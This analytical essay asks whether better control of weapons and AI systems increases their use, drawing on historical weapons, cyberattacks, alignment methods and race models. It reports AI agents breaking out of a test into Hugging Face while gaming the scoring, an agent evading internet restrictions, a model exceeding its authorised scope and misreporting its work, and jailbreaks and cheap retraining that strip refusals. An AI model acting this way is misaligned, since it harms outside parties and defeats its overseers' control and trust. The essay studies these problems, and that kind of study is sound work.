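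Poor control was one of several reasons the United States renounced biological weapons, which its own officials considered nearly useless. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 treaty banning them and then secretly expanded its programme. The danger of uncontrollable epidemics did not stop it from building these weapons, though it is not known to have used them in war after signing.

The staff did see one possible use for incapacitating biological agents, a first strike against an "unprepared, undefended and unsophisticated enemy" that could not escalate. They gave "third world" countries as the example. As with gas in Ethiopia, the weapon looked more usable when the victim could not retaliate.

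Tear gas is an example of how a milder weapon could come into wider use. The United States had publicly justified using it in Vietnam as humanitarian and for riot control. By 1969, the staff wrote, the practice had escalated, and troops were using tear gas together with high explosives and other lethal weapons, which made it easier to kill the enemy with fewer American casualties. The United States had renounced the first use of lethal chemicals but was using this less harmful one in battle.

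### The attack on Iraqi banks that did not happen

Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the Pentagon and American intelligence agencies planned a cyberattack to freeze billions of dollars in Saddam Hussein's bank accounts, which would have left him with no money to pay his troops. Markoff and Shanker (2009), in the New York Times report *U.S. Weighs Risks of Civilian Harm in Cyberwarfare*, quote a senior official who was sure the attack would work and said "we had the tools." But officials in the Bush administration feared that the damage would spread to banks across the Middle East, Europe and perhaps the United States, and the attack never received approval.

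This is the clearest case of leaders holding back a weapon because they could not confine its effects. The planners were confident it would work, so doubts about its reliability do not explain the decision. But the evidence is limited to what officials told reporters six years later, and they may have left out other reasons. The administration also feared a particular kind of harm, a financial crisis that could reach American and allied banks, and it still went on to invade Iraq.

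Four years later Bush approved a narrower attack. Nextgov's *The cyberwar plan, not just a defensive game* (2009) reports that in May 2007 he ordered the National Security Agency to attack the mobile phones and computers that insurgents in Iraq used to plan roadside bombings. The contrast suggests that a more confined target made approval easier, but the expected benefit had also changed, because by 2007 the bombs were killing American troops in Iraq.

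Uncertainty about a weapon's effects can also lead governments to restrict who may authorise its use. Under American rules described in The Express Tribune's *US had cyberattack plan if Iran nuclear dispute led to conflict*, only the president could order an offensive cyberattack, as with nuclear weapons. The newspaper noted that people only vaguely understood the ultimate effects of cyberweapons.

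### Stuxnet and NotPetya

Stuxnet was a malicious program that damaged centrifuges used to enrich uranium at Iran's Natanz plant. Security researchers discovered it in 2010. Most analysts attribute it to the United States and Israel, though neither has formally acknowledged it. The program did damage only where it found a particular arrangement of industrial equipment. An infected USB drive could pass it to no more than three computers, and it was set to stop spreading after a date in June 2012.

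These limits did not keep Stuxnet inside Natanz. Its designers had much better control over what it destroyed than over where it spread. The security company Symantec counted about 100,000 infected computers by September 2010, roughly two-fifths of them outside Iran, but few of their owners suffered serious damage because the destructive part of the program stayed inactive.

Stuxnet fits the claim that control makes use easier, since its makers took great care to confine the damage and then released it. It is less clear whether it added to the total use of force. American officials later told reporters that one aim had been to persuade Israel not to bomb Iran's nuclear sites. If Israel would otherwise have bombed them, Stuxnet replaced a more destructive attack.

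NotPetya had no comparable limits. In June 2017 attackers hid it in an update to accounting software that many Ukrainian businesses used. It spread automatically through company networks and made data unreadable. It displayed a ransom demand, but paying did not restore the files. It spread abroad through the internal networks of companies with offices in Ukraine. It disrupted the Danish shipping company Maersk, the American drug maker Merck and many others, and the White House estimated the total damage at about $10 billion.

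The United States and Britain blamed the Russian military for NotPetya, and Russia denied responsibility. Outsiders do not know whether the attackers wanted it to spread beyond Ukraine, failed to foresee that it would, or did not care. It also hit Russian companies, including the oil producer Rosneft, which suggests the attackers did not fully control or predict how it spread. But most of the damage fell on other countries. Western governments did not formally accuse Russia until February 2018, and the American sanctions that followed cost Russia far less than NotPetya had cost its victims.

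### Who bears the stray harm

Poor control deters people from using a weapon only if they expect to suffer from the stray harm, care about it or have to answer for it. Suppose, in the simple decision model, that a weapon would do 40 units of harm beyond its target. A leader who weighs 30 of those units against using it will be much more reluctant than one who weighs 4, though the victims would suffer equally in both cases.

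The Bush administration considered the damage to Western banks. The attackers who released NotPetya seem to have given little weight to the damage to Maersk or Merck, either because they did not expect it or because they did not expect to suffer for it. Italy had little reason to fear retaliation from its victims in Ethiopia. At Loos, British generals thought the chance of a breakthrough was worth the risk that gas would blow back on their own troops, as some of it did. An attacker that expects to bear some of the unintended harm therefore has a reason to hold back, but a large enough expected benefit can outweigh it.

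This explanation can become circular if the only evidence of what leaders expected is what they did, so that those who used a weapon must have expected to escape the harm and those who held back must have expected to bear it. The cases are more convincing where outsiders could have judged the risk beforehand. It was clear before Italy attacked that Ethiopia could not retaliate with gas, and clear before 1939 that bombers endangered London and Berlin. NotPetya is a weaker case because the attackers' expectations are unknown.

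If the explanation is right, better control will also change some users' behaviour more than others'. If engineers removed all 40 units of stray harm, the first leader's threshold would fall by 30 and the second's by 4. If the benefits were spread evenly, as in the earlier example, the first would use the weapon on 30 more occasions out of 100 and the second on 4 more. Bush might have approved the attack on Iraqi banks if there had been a reliable way to confine it. A reliable way to confine NotPetya would probably have spared Maersk without making an attack on Ukraine much more likely, but the attackers had little reason to spend time or money building one.

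## Where does the comparison with controllable AI hold?

A company that releases an unpredictable AI system suffers some of the stray harm itself. In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot on Twitter, and users soon got it to repeat racial slurs and deny the Holocaust. Nielsen argues that this public failure gave later companies a reason to develop alignment techniques. If attackers hold back weapons whose stray harm would fall on themselves, we should expect AI companies to hold back systems that could embarrass them and release more of the ones they can control.

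### Why alignment could speed up dangerous AI

Nielsen's comparison with the system that controls when a nuclear bomb explodes is part of a longer argument. He argues that companies have to make an AI system do roughly what customers want before they can sell it widely. Sales and investment then pay for more capable systems, which help people discover new technologies, including dangerous ones such as engineered viruses. Other people remove the safeguards or build versions without them. Nielsen therefore calls practical alignment work "extremely accelerationist", meaning it brings dangerous systems closer.

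*ASI existential risk* (Nielsen, 2025) describes alignment as safety that the market supplies. ASI, or artificial superintelligence, is a system that outperforms people at almost any intellectual task. Companies pay for alignment because polite, obedient products sell. They have much less reason to pay for measures that protect against harm to everyone, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA. In his 2026 essay, Nielsen compares aligning a powerful AI system to making matches safe. Societies control fire through building materials, alarms and fire codes, because a match that lights a stove can also burn down a house.

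Safeguards inside a model are also easy to remove. Nielsen cites a group led by the biologist Kevin Esvelt that spent a few hundred dollars retraining a model anyone could download. The retrained model was far more helpful to someone trying to produce a pandemic virus.

Some readers thought Nielsen was against aligning AI. He replied by comparing alignment to weight training for a swimmer with weak arms, which would help but would not be enough on its own to reach the Olympics. He thinks control is useful but people confuse it with safety. In his view, a system that gives its users enough destructive power is dangerous whoever controls it.

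The history of weapons can support only the first step of this argument, that control makes people more willing to adopt a technology. It provides no evidence about whether advanced AI will discover cheap ways to kill millions of people. If AI won't, the argument fails even if alignment speeds up adoption.

### Which techniques make misuse easier?

Nielsen is concerned with how fast AI becomes powerful, while Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, ask who could direct a system that is already powerful enough to dominate humanity. If the system is misaligned, it may seize power for its own purposes, which they call takeover. If it is aligned, the people it obeys may use it to seize power themselves, which they call misuse.

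Whether alignment makes misuse more likely depends on the techniques that developers use, since the risk does not follow from the definition of alignment. A system aligned with everyone's interests would not help some people harm others. A partly aligned system might be safe enough not to seize power but too unreliable to carry out a long criminal plan.

The best-known technique is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare a model's answers and choose the better one. A second model learns to predict their choices, and developers adjust the first model so that its answers score well. In a variant called constitutional AI, a model that applies written principles replaces the human judges.

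Developers generally use these methods to make a model helpful, honest and harmless. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung judge that training for helpfulness and honesty raises the risk of misuse, because a model that follows instructions and tells the truth is more useful to someone making a weapon. Training for harmlessness reduces this risk by teaching the model to refuse. But users keep finding prompts, known as jailbreaks, that get round the refusals, and a small amount of further training can remove them. "Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback" introduced one method of training for harmlessness and acknowledged that the method could also make it easier to train "pernicious systems".

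OpenAI trained GPT-4 to be helpful before training it to be harmless. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) quotes an outside tester who used the model between these two stages and found that it tried to satisfy any request. When he posed as a radical opponent of AI, it suggested assassinating leaders in the field and named them. The training that made this version more useful to ordinary customers had also made it more useful to a would-be killer, though nobody claims that OpenAI meant to release it.

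Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reach a similar conclusion about representation engineering, in which developers alter a model's internal activity to make it, for example, more honest or less inclined to seek power. The same method can make it less honest. They also argue that a model that adapts whenever its user's goals change is easier to misuse than one whose goals stay fixed, but that the fixed goals may no longer match what people want later. They leave open which kind of model current techniques produce.

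Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think two other approaches need not increase misuse. Robustness research tries to keep a model's behaviour stable when it receives unfamiliar or deliberately misleading inputs. If it succeeded, there would be fewer jailbreaks, and nobody would gain a new way to choose the model's goals. AI control aims to limit the damage a system can do even if it is working against its makers, though this would be hard to put into practice without other drawbacks. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung would like more research on methods that prevent a takeover without giving anybody fine control over what an AI system does.

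Their claim about robustness is convincing for misuse by customers but less so for misuse by owners. A government that had trained a model to spread propaganda would also want it to be robust, so that citizens couldn't use jailbreaks to get accurate answers from it. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, discuss the view that jailbreaks are a safeguard for freedom, much like the private networks that people use to get round internet censorship. Making models robust would remove that safeguard.

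Ball and Hackemann argue that alignment methods are already tools of censorship. They cite reports that China's internet regulator requires developers to test their models on 20,000 to 70,000 questions and to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that the model must refuse. About half of these prompts concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. The ability to control chatbots may have led to their use in China as well as their misuse. Western chatbots are not available there, and a government that strict would probably not have allowed domestic ones if developers had been unable to make them follow the official line.

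Dictators need soldiers and officials to carry out their orders, and these people sometimes refuse, leak secrets or change sides. An AI system that did the same work and always obeyed would remove that limit on a dictator's power.

Misaligned AI could also do great harm, so neither Ball and Hackemann nor Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung want alignment research to stop. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung accept that their conclusion is speculative, since it rests on a few current techniques.

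### Matching the kinds of control

Each kind of control over weapons has a counterpart in AI, with its own precedents.

| Control over a weapon | Counterpart in AI | Closest precedents | Effect on use in those cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of effect | Following instructions closely, without side effects | Guided bombs; the cancelled cyberattack on Iraqi banks | Accuracy opened new targets and mattered most when the attacker had little at stake; fear of side effects stopped the cyberattack |
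| Reliability | Dependable work over long tasks | Surveys about drone strikes; British resistance to using gas in 1944 | A higher chance of success raised support for an attack |
| Control of authorisation | Limits on who can use a model, and for what | Coded locks on nuclear weapons | Locks probably made wide deployment more acceptable, but had no known effect on a decision to fire |

Instruction-following in AI is like accuracy in weapons because both reduce harm to things the user did not mean to affect. Someone who asks an AI assistant to free up space on a computer wants it to delete temporary files, not family photographs. If guided bombs are a good precedent, better instruction-following will matter most for jobs that people consider barely worth the risk, such as letting an assistant make payments without asking first.

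Reliability may matter even more for AI than for bombs. A bomb has to work once, while an AI system on a long task has to get many steps right. If each step succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of completing n steps without an error is pⁿ. A system that gets 99 per cent of steps right completes a 100-step task 37 per cent of the time. At 99.9 per cent, it completes the same task 90 per cent of the time. The longest task it can complete at least half the time grows from about 70 steps to almost 700. A small improvement per step can therefore make many more tasks worth attempting, for criminals as well as honest users. Real systems can notice and correct some of their mistakes, so the formula probably understates what they can do.

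Limits on access to an AI model resemble locks, and how much they prevent depends on which parts of the model a person can reach. Anyone who can send messages to a model can attempt a jailbreak. Retraining it requires either a service that allows retraining or a copy of its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Representation engineering requires access to the model's internal activity. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung consider publishing the weights the riskiest way to release a model, because it gives everyone access to all of these methods. A model's safeguards, like the early combination locks on warheads, only delay a skilled intruder, and someone who downloads the weights has unlimited time to get past them.

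The easiest changes to make to a chatbot are also the shallowest. Ball and Hackemann explain that a company can rewrite a chatbot's hidden instructions with almost no resources, while removing knowledge from its original training data takes enormous resources. Elon Musk apparently had the hidden instructions of his company's chatbot, Grok, rewritten to make it reflect his political views. Some of the changes also led Grok to praise Hitler, which even Musk did not want, so his control of the effect was poor.

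If nuclear locks are a guide, access limits will affect how widely companies deploy powerful models more than what permitted users do with them. Access limits also offer no protection against the companies and governments that own the models, just as nuclear locks offer none against the people who hold the codes.

### ChatGPT and training from human feedback

The success of ChatGPT is the most direct evidence that control increases the use of AI. OpenAI released it in November 2022 after training it with RLHF. Earlier chatbots often gave offensive answers. Nielsen argues that RLHF made ChatGPT much more polite, and that users, governments and the media saw this as a major improvement. In his 2023 notes he suggested that if ChatGPT had behaved like Tay, newspapers would still mention AI only briefly on their inside pages.

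The comparison between ChatGPT and Tay is rough. Tay appeared more than six years earlier, used much weaker technology and learned from the people who were abusing it. ChatGPT could have attracted more users than Tay even if its replies had been more offensive.

In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Paul Christiano (2023), a pioneer of RLHF, defends his work on it between 2017 and 2020 against the charge that the research did more harm than good. He writes that RLHF was "just not that important to the bottom line right now", because training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well and cruder techniques could fix many obvious faults. He also argues that holding RLHF back would have led people to underestimate AI for longer, so that progress would have been more abrupt once they noticed. But he does not defend every advance in RLHF, and writes that alignment research should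 address real alignment problems.

One reader commented on the post that RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) was roughly the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model. The reader guessed that ChatGPT had advanced AI research as much as about $10 billion of extra investment would have, by raising OpenAI's value and setting off a race between Google and Microsoft. But ChatGPT also had a better underlying model than GPT-3 and a free chat window. OpenAI had already made models trained with human feedback the default for paying developers in January 2022, and the public response was much smaller. Human feedback was therefore not enough by itself to cause the boom, though it may have been necessary.

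In another comment on the post, a reader says that without Christiano's work, the team behind ChatGPT would have used RLHF anyway or found something equally good. The commenter adds that if nobody had adopted RLHF, the most likely reason would be that cruder methods worked just as well. This is a good defence of Christiano, because one researcher made little difference to the outcome if other teams were bound to find some way to make chatbots behave. But it isn't much of an objection to Nielsen, because those teams had a strong reason to look for one, since well-behaved chatbots are easier to sell.

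Most of ChatGPT's use was probably additional, since few of its users would otherwise have used a less controllable chatbot. ChatGPT is therefore good evidence that alignment helped a consumer product spread. It is much weaker evidence about misuse, because a person who wants help with a weapon needs different things from a model than a person who wants help with a letter.

### The model that OpenAI shelved

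On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back and did not always report accurately what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its scope and authorisation.

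Compared with its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, the model wrote better, handled complex jobs on its own and was less prone to avoiding work, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted*. It was apparently better at finishing long tasks but worse at keeping to what the user had asked for. As with the cancelled cyberattack on Iraqi banks, the people in charge held back something they expected to work because they could not keep it within limits.

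The decision supports the claim that poor control keeps AI systems off the market, but it probably reduced AI use less than it seems. Customers still had GPT-6 Astra, so some use of the new model would only have replaced use of the old one. The added use would have come from jobs that customers did not trust the older model to do with so little human help.

OpenAI also had other reasons for caution. According to Digital Trends, hundreds of its AI agents had broken into the company Hugging Face that summer during a cybersecurity test, and a Senate subcommittee was about to hold a hearing on rogue agents. OpenAI had halted training of its most powerful models a week earlier, after an agent found a way around its internet restrictions, though the company described GPT-6.1 Astra as a separate case. Under less scrutiny, OpenAI might have released Astra with the same faults.

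Mediafax's *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare* reports that OpenAI gave no new release date. According to Digital Trends, the company is investigating the causes of the problems and hopes to build future GPT-6 models from the same base model. OpenAI is therefore trying to fix the problems, and if it succeeds, its stated reason for holding the model back will no longer apply.

Whether the public benefits from releasing a repaired model depends on how much risk remains. Guest and colleagues describe a "dangerous valley", in which a system is safe enough for its developer to release but not safe enough to benefit society. To use invented numbers, suppose that releasing a system would earn its developer 100, and that a serious accident would cost the developer 500 and society as a whole, including the developer, 5,000. The developer will release the system if the chance of an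 accident is below 20 per cent, but society gains only if it is below 2 per cent.

| Chance of an accident | Does the developer release? | Expected result for society |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | No | 0 |
| 10% | Yes | −400 |
| 1% | Yes | +50 |

In this example, alignment work that cuts the chance of an accident from 30 to 10 per cent makes society worse off, because the developer then releases a system that nobody would have released before. Cutting the chance further, to 1 per cent, makes society better off than if the developer had never released the system. The problem is that the developer bears only part of the harm, as do leaders who leave civilian deaths out of their calculations. Guest and colleagues suggest letting regulators block releases that carry more risk than society will accept. They expect that, under such rules, public support for alignment research would do far more good than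 harm.

### Weapons that are "not reliable enough"

People also often cite unreliability as a reason to keep AI out of decisions to kill. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) warns that a targeting model trained in forests may misidentify vehicles in a desert. Such failures are hard to detect in advance because engineers often cannot tell what a model bases its decisions on, and commanders may trust it too much.

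In February 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused to let the US defence department use them for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets with no human involved. The department wanted to be free to use the models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that fully autonomous weapons might prove important for national defence, but that current AI was not reliable enough to run them and the proper oversight they needed did not yet exist. He said that Anthropic had offered to help the department improve the AI's reliability.

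He objected to mass surveillance because he considered it incompatible with democratic values. A more reliable model would weaken the case against autonomous weapons, but not this objection. It could even strengthen the objection, since a government could watch more people with a model that made fewer mistakes.

Armed forces have adopted AI despite warnings that it is unreliable. Simmons-Edler and colleagues list 26 military systems that use AI, from nine countries, and class 14 of them as deployed. One is Russia's Lancet, a drone that crashes into its target and can reportedly identify it without human help. The list gives examples rather than a representative sample, and the systems vary in how autonomous they are. Even so, it suggests that governments will accept unreliable AI when they want its advantages badly enough, as British generals accepted unreliable gas at Loos.

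Unreliability could even encourage fighting. Armed forces cannot fully test AI weapons in peacetime, and Simmons-Edler and colleagues suggest that policymakers may look for conflicts in which to try them out. They give no example of a government doing this. If governments did, better peacetime testing would remove a reason to fight and make war less likely.

Even if engineers made autonomous weapons reliable, other restraints on their use could remain. Commanders can forbid attacks that their weapons would allow, as General McChrystal did in Afghanistan, and fear of retaliation can deter attacks, as it did with gas in Europe. But a commander's ban lasts only as long as the commander wants it to, and fear of retaliation does not protect people who cannot retaliate. Amodei's other condition for autonomous weapons, proper oversight, would also still apply. Engineers can work on reliability by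 themselves, but oversight would depend largely on the same government that wanted no limits on its use of the models except those set by law.

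## Where does the comparison with controllable AI fail?

A commander who does not trust a weapon can leave it in its bunker. The gas cylinders at Loos did nothing until soldiers opened them, and NotPetya could not spread until somebody released it. Stored weapons sometimes leak or explode, but poor control mostly prevents harm by discouraging use. With a very capable AI system, poor control could itself cause harm. If the system had goals that its makers did not intend, it might copy itself, acquire money and computers, and resist attempts to switch it off.

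The simple decision model counts only the occasions when a leader chooses to strike. But an AI system can also cause harm by acting against everyone's wishes, and alignment reduces that harm. Someone who fears that alignment will give a dictator obedient machines has to compare that risk with the risk from machines that no one controls.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, assume that AI systems whose capabilities are ahead of safety research remain dangerous even if developers stop improving them. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, calls this danger state hazard, and adds a separate step hazard from training a more capable model whose properties nobody yet knows. A pause in development removes only the step hazard. The state hazard remains, whereas a warhead in a guarded bunker has very little of it.

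The best reply is that somebody still has to build and run the AI system. If fear of losing control stopped developers from doing so, there would be no system that could escape. Nielsen can therefore worry about alignment work without denying that a misaligned system would be dangerous.

Another reply is that AI systems may not fail in such a hostile way. *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, a 2026 essay by a researcher with ties to OpenAI and Harvard, describes the failures of current models as "bounded misalignment". A model may take a request too literally or break obvious rules to finish a task, but it does not pretend to do one thing while secretly pursuing an unrelated goal. If so, developers can use one model to monitor another without worrying that the two will conspire. The author accepts that this could change as models become more capable.

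### People use AI before they can control it

In July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents were taking part in a cybersecurity test, and OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported that the agents' actions seemed mainly aimed at working out how the test was scored. This behaviour fits the description of bounded misalignment, but it still harmed an outside company.

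The attack delayed OpenAI by weeks. In August the company said it had paused one kind of training of its latest models for two weeks. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August and began releasing GPT-6 Astra to selected customers on 3 September. When it halted training again later that month, it said it would resume once it was confident in additional safeguards.

Without a well-controlled AI system, people therefore usually seem to use a poorly controlled one. If so, the main effect of better control is that people switch from poorly controlled systems to well-controlled ones, which reduces harm.

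But these pauses, and OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, also show that failures of control slow developers down. Better alignment would have prevented some of the delay. It might also prevent the small, visible accidents that persuade companies and governments to take the larger danger seriously. How much is lost by avoiding a pause depends on whether safety research would catch up during it, and two weeks is little time for that.

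### Refusals and coded locks

A permissive action link unlocks a warhead for anyone who has the right code, whatever the target. An AI model, unlike a bomb, can also respond to the purpose of a request. If its training worked perfectly, a model trained to refuse to help make biological weapons would refuse its owner as well as a stranger. Accuracy makes a bomb more useful in both just and unjust attacks, while a model that refused only harmful requests could become more useful for good purposes and less useful for bad ones.

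Whoever decides what an AI model refuses has a role similar to that of the US president, who holds the codes for American nuclear weapons. But the president is elected, whereas the decision about a commercial AI model usually belongs to the company that trained it. This is why Anthropic could deny the US defence department some uses of its models.

*It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* argues against relying on a model's character to stop a group of people from seizing power. A human official can go home, read the news and talk to a neighbour, but a model in a secure government facility sees little beyond its task, so it may not be able to tell that the task is part of a plot. The paper credits Edward Snowden's leaks with improving civil liberties in the United States, but opposes letting an AI system decide to leak secrets.

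Armed forces also need systems that behave predictably, so the author expects strong pressure to use models with fewer refusals in classified work. Refusals could then be weakest where outsiders are least able to notice an abuse of power. The essay's alternative is to give legislatures, courts, journalists and citizens strong AI systems to watch the government. An AI monitor could read every document, and its operators could erase its memory afterwards, so they might let it see more secrets than they would a human inspector.

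A model's refusals are a much weaker safeguard after theft than a lock on a warhead, because the model's weights can be copied. Someone who steals a warhead has only that one, while someone who copies the weights can make any number of further copies and start again if an attempt to remove the refusals fails. The owner still has the original, so may not notice the theft.

Suppose ten organisations hold a model's weights, and each has an independent 2 per cent chance of losing a copy in a given year. The chance of at least one leak that year is about 18 per cent, and a single leak could make the model available to anyone. Retraining the model to remove its refusals may then cost only a few hundred dollars, as it did in the experiment by Esvelt's group.

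If a developer publishes a model's weights, people can get them without stealing them. Because such open models keep improving, the essay describes refusals to answer questions about biological and similar weapons as a way to "buy time" for other defences, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, detecting new viruses early and producing vaccines faster.

### Most AI use is civilian

In the invented example of the leader with 100 chances to strike, every extra strike killed or injured people. An extra use of AI is more likely to produce a letter or a piece of software, so a rise in AI use is not in itself a harm and could be a great benefit. *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* cites a prediction by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI might help prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious diseases. Guided bombs have no comparable potential benefit, although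 Amodei's prediction is still only a hope.

Some extra use could also reduce misuse. The same essay argues that AI will eventually help defenders more than attackers in cybersecurity, though it acknowledges that attackers may adopt the technology sooner. Companies neglect security partly because programmers' time is expensive and new features earn more money than repairs. If AI makes programming cheap, companies can afford both. A hospital that can't pay for overnight security staff could have software that installs updates and watches for intruders.

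The reply, which Nielsen's argument relies on, is that harmless uses pay for more capable and more dangerous systems. But use and development don't have to rise together. In Gan's model, three competing companies use half of their computing power for research, 5 per cent for safety and 45 per cent for serving customers. If they adopted the common limit that maximised their joint payoff, research would fall to almost nothing and customers would get nearly 95 per cent. The exact split means little, because the model leaves out the revenue from customers and the benefit to them. Still, the model shows how a rule could slow the development of dangerous systems while leaving more computing power for ordinary use.

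### Restraint without retaliation

Leaders who considered using nuclear weapons had to think about retaliation, a wider war and the anger of allies, and none has used one in war since 1945. People use AI every day, by contrast, and someone who misuses it may be hard to identify. Threats against a government also do not deter an AI system that has escaped that government's control.

This makes the nuclear record less reassuring about AI. In the earlier invented example, cutting the weapon's destructive effect to one-fifth lowered the expected harm only from 100 to 76, because 70 of the 100 came from retaliation and other reactions. Without those 70, the same cut would have lowered it from 30 to 6. Better control could therefore change decisions about AI more than smaller warheads have changed decisions about nuclear weapons.

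A shared danger can replace some of the missing restraint. In the model by Fudenberg and Koh, a disaster permanently ends the profits of both competing firms, so each has a selfish reason to avoid it. Each can also threaten to race if the other does. But this works less well if firms can hide what they have built. The longer a new model stays secret before its release, the larger the lead a firm can gain before its rival responds, and the more tempting it is to break an understanding that both will go slowly.

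An experiment suggests that people respond to each other in this way, though not always for the better. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired participants in an invented technology race. In each round, a player could choose safe development and advance 1 step, or unsafe development and advance 1.5 steps for a higher immediate payoff. Each unsafe choice raised the player's own risk of a setback after winning or tying the race, up to a maximum that differed between groups.

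The planned comparison found no significant difference in unsafe choices between groups with a maximum risk of 60 per cent and 90 per cent. Players' general attitudes to risk did not predict their choices either. In a later, exploratory analysis of 338 players, they were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so, and tended to choose it more often when they fell behind.

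If real developers behaved like these players, making unsafe development somewhat less risky might not change how often they chose it, but seeing a rival act recklessly would. However, the players risked only a setback to themselves, with no danger to anyone else, so the game is better evidence of how people respond to competition than of how they weigh a catastrophe.

### When competition cancels a safety gain

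*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes a race model that Armstrong and colleagues published in 2016. In the model, several firms compete to build a very powerful AI system, and the firm with the highest score wins. Each firm can raise its score by cutting safety, which encourages its rivals to do the same. The winner's level of safety determines the chance of a disaster that leaves every firm with nothing.

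The political scientist Robert Trager and several co-authors developed a related model of the trade-off between safety and performance. GovAI's *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* introduces the model with a puzzle in which researchers discover how to align many AI systems at little cost and tell every company and government how to do it. Several years later, the systems that companies release are still as risky as before.

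Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* argues that competition can turn a gain in safety into one in performance. For each level of safety, a firm can achieve only a certain maximum performance. A safety discovery raises that maximum, so the firm can either make its system safer at the same performance or build a more powerful system at the same risk. A firm that uses the discovery only to reduce risk may lose to a rival that builds the more powerful system.

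The rule for the invented strikes also applies here, with performance in place of the number of uses. If a discovery halves the risk per unit of performance, firms that double their performance cancel the whole reduction in risk, and firms that more than double it raise total risk.

According to Modeling Cooperation, an overall rise in risk is possible in Trager's model but highly unlikely in practice. Risk would rise only if the safety improvement worked at every level of performance and the winner of the contest depended on performance according to one particular formula. The safety gain could be completely lost under less restrictive assumptions.

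Firms that are already at the highest performance they can afford cannot make this exchange, so all of the improvement goes into safety. Safety research may therefore help most when firms care least about safety, because reckless firms are already building the most powerful systems they can. Moderately careful firms have held back some performance, and a small improvement in safety may encourage them to use it. A large improvement takes them to their performance limit, and any further improvement reduces risk.

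### Cheap computing power and weak rules

*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) examines whether cheaper computing power would make AI safer. In its model, each developer buys computing power and divides it between performance and safety. A developer's chance of winning equals its share of total performance. In the main version, any developer can cause a disaster, whether or not it wins, and a disaster harms everyone.

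The odds that a developer avoids causing a disaster are

s = A × Xₛ^α × p^(−θ), where p = B × Xₚ^β

Xₛ and Xₚ are the amounts of computing power used for safety and performance. A and B measure how productive each kind of work is, and α and β measure how strongly its results respond to more computing power. The important term is θ, which measures how much harder a system becomes to make safe as its performance, p, rises.

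If a developer multiplies both amounts of computing power by c, the odds of avoiding a disaster change by a factor of c^(α − θβ). The odds fall if θ is greater than α/β. Suppose α and β are both 0.5 and the developer starts with a 90 per cent chance of avoiding a disaster. Doubling all of its computing power reduces that chance to about 88 per cent if θ is 1.5, but raises it to about 91 per cent if θ is 0.5.

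Jensen and colleagues found the same dividing line when they let two identical developers choose their own spending. Cheaper computing power reduced safety when θ was above α/β and increased it when θ was below. They checked this by solving the model for many sets of parameter values, but did not prove it in general.

Alignment research could therefore matter in two ways. Raising A makes every system safer. Lowering θ makes powerful systems easier to align. If θ falls below α/β, cheaper computing power stops being a danger and starts to help. Jensen and colleagues suggest that θ may be low, or even negative, where customers will buy only safe products, as with self-driving cars. But customers have less reason to insist on protection against a catastrophe that would mostly harm other people.

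In the model, subsidizing one developer is also a remedy for racing. A large enough subsidy can make a disaster as unlikely as desired, because rivals can no longer compete and the subsidized developer can afford to spend heavily on safety. But this would leave one company holding the code to the most powerful system.

Safety measures can also fail without a race. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a company that builds a general-purpose AI system and another that adapts it for customers. Suppose that without regulation, the builder would bring safety to a level of 1 and the adapter would then raise it to 2. A regulator then requires the adapter, but not the builder, to reach 1.6.

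If the two share revenue equally and the adapter can still make a profit, the builder may spend nothing on safety, since the adapter must reach 1.6 anyway. The builder loses some revenue but saves more in costs, and final safety falls from 2 to 1.6. These numbers are invented, but they follow from the simplest version of the model. Laufer and colleagues find that suitable requirements on both companies prevent this and can even leave both better off.

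### Two race models from 2026

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, safety advances at a fixed speed, g, a fraction of the firms' top speed. Firms can race, or they can pace themselves by advancing only as fast as safety does. Pacing carries no risk of disaster. Racing makes profits grow faster but exposes both firms to disaster at a rate λ, which can be averaged over the race.

Let m be the growth rate of profits when both firms race. If they pace themselves, profits grow at only g × m. Pacing therefore pays both firms at least as well as racing when

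λ ≥ (1 − g) × m

Suppose the firms' top growth rate, m, is 10 per cent a year and safety advances at half that speed. Pacing then lowers the firms' growth by 5 percentage points a year, so it is worthwhile if the risk from racing is at least 5 per cent a year. If safety research speeds up to 80 per cent of top speed, pacing lowers growth by only 2 points and is worthwhile at a risk of 2 per cent. In this model, faster progress in safety therefore makes restraint more attractive, which counts against the view that alignment work can only speed up a race.

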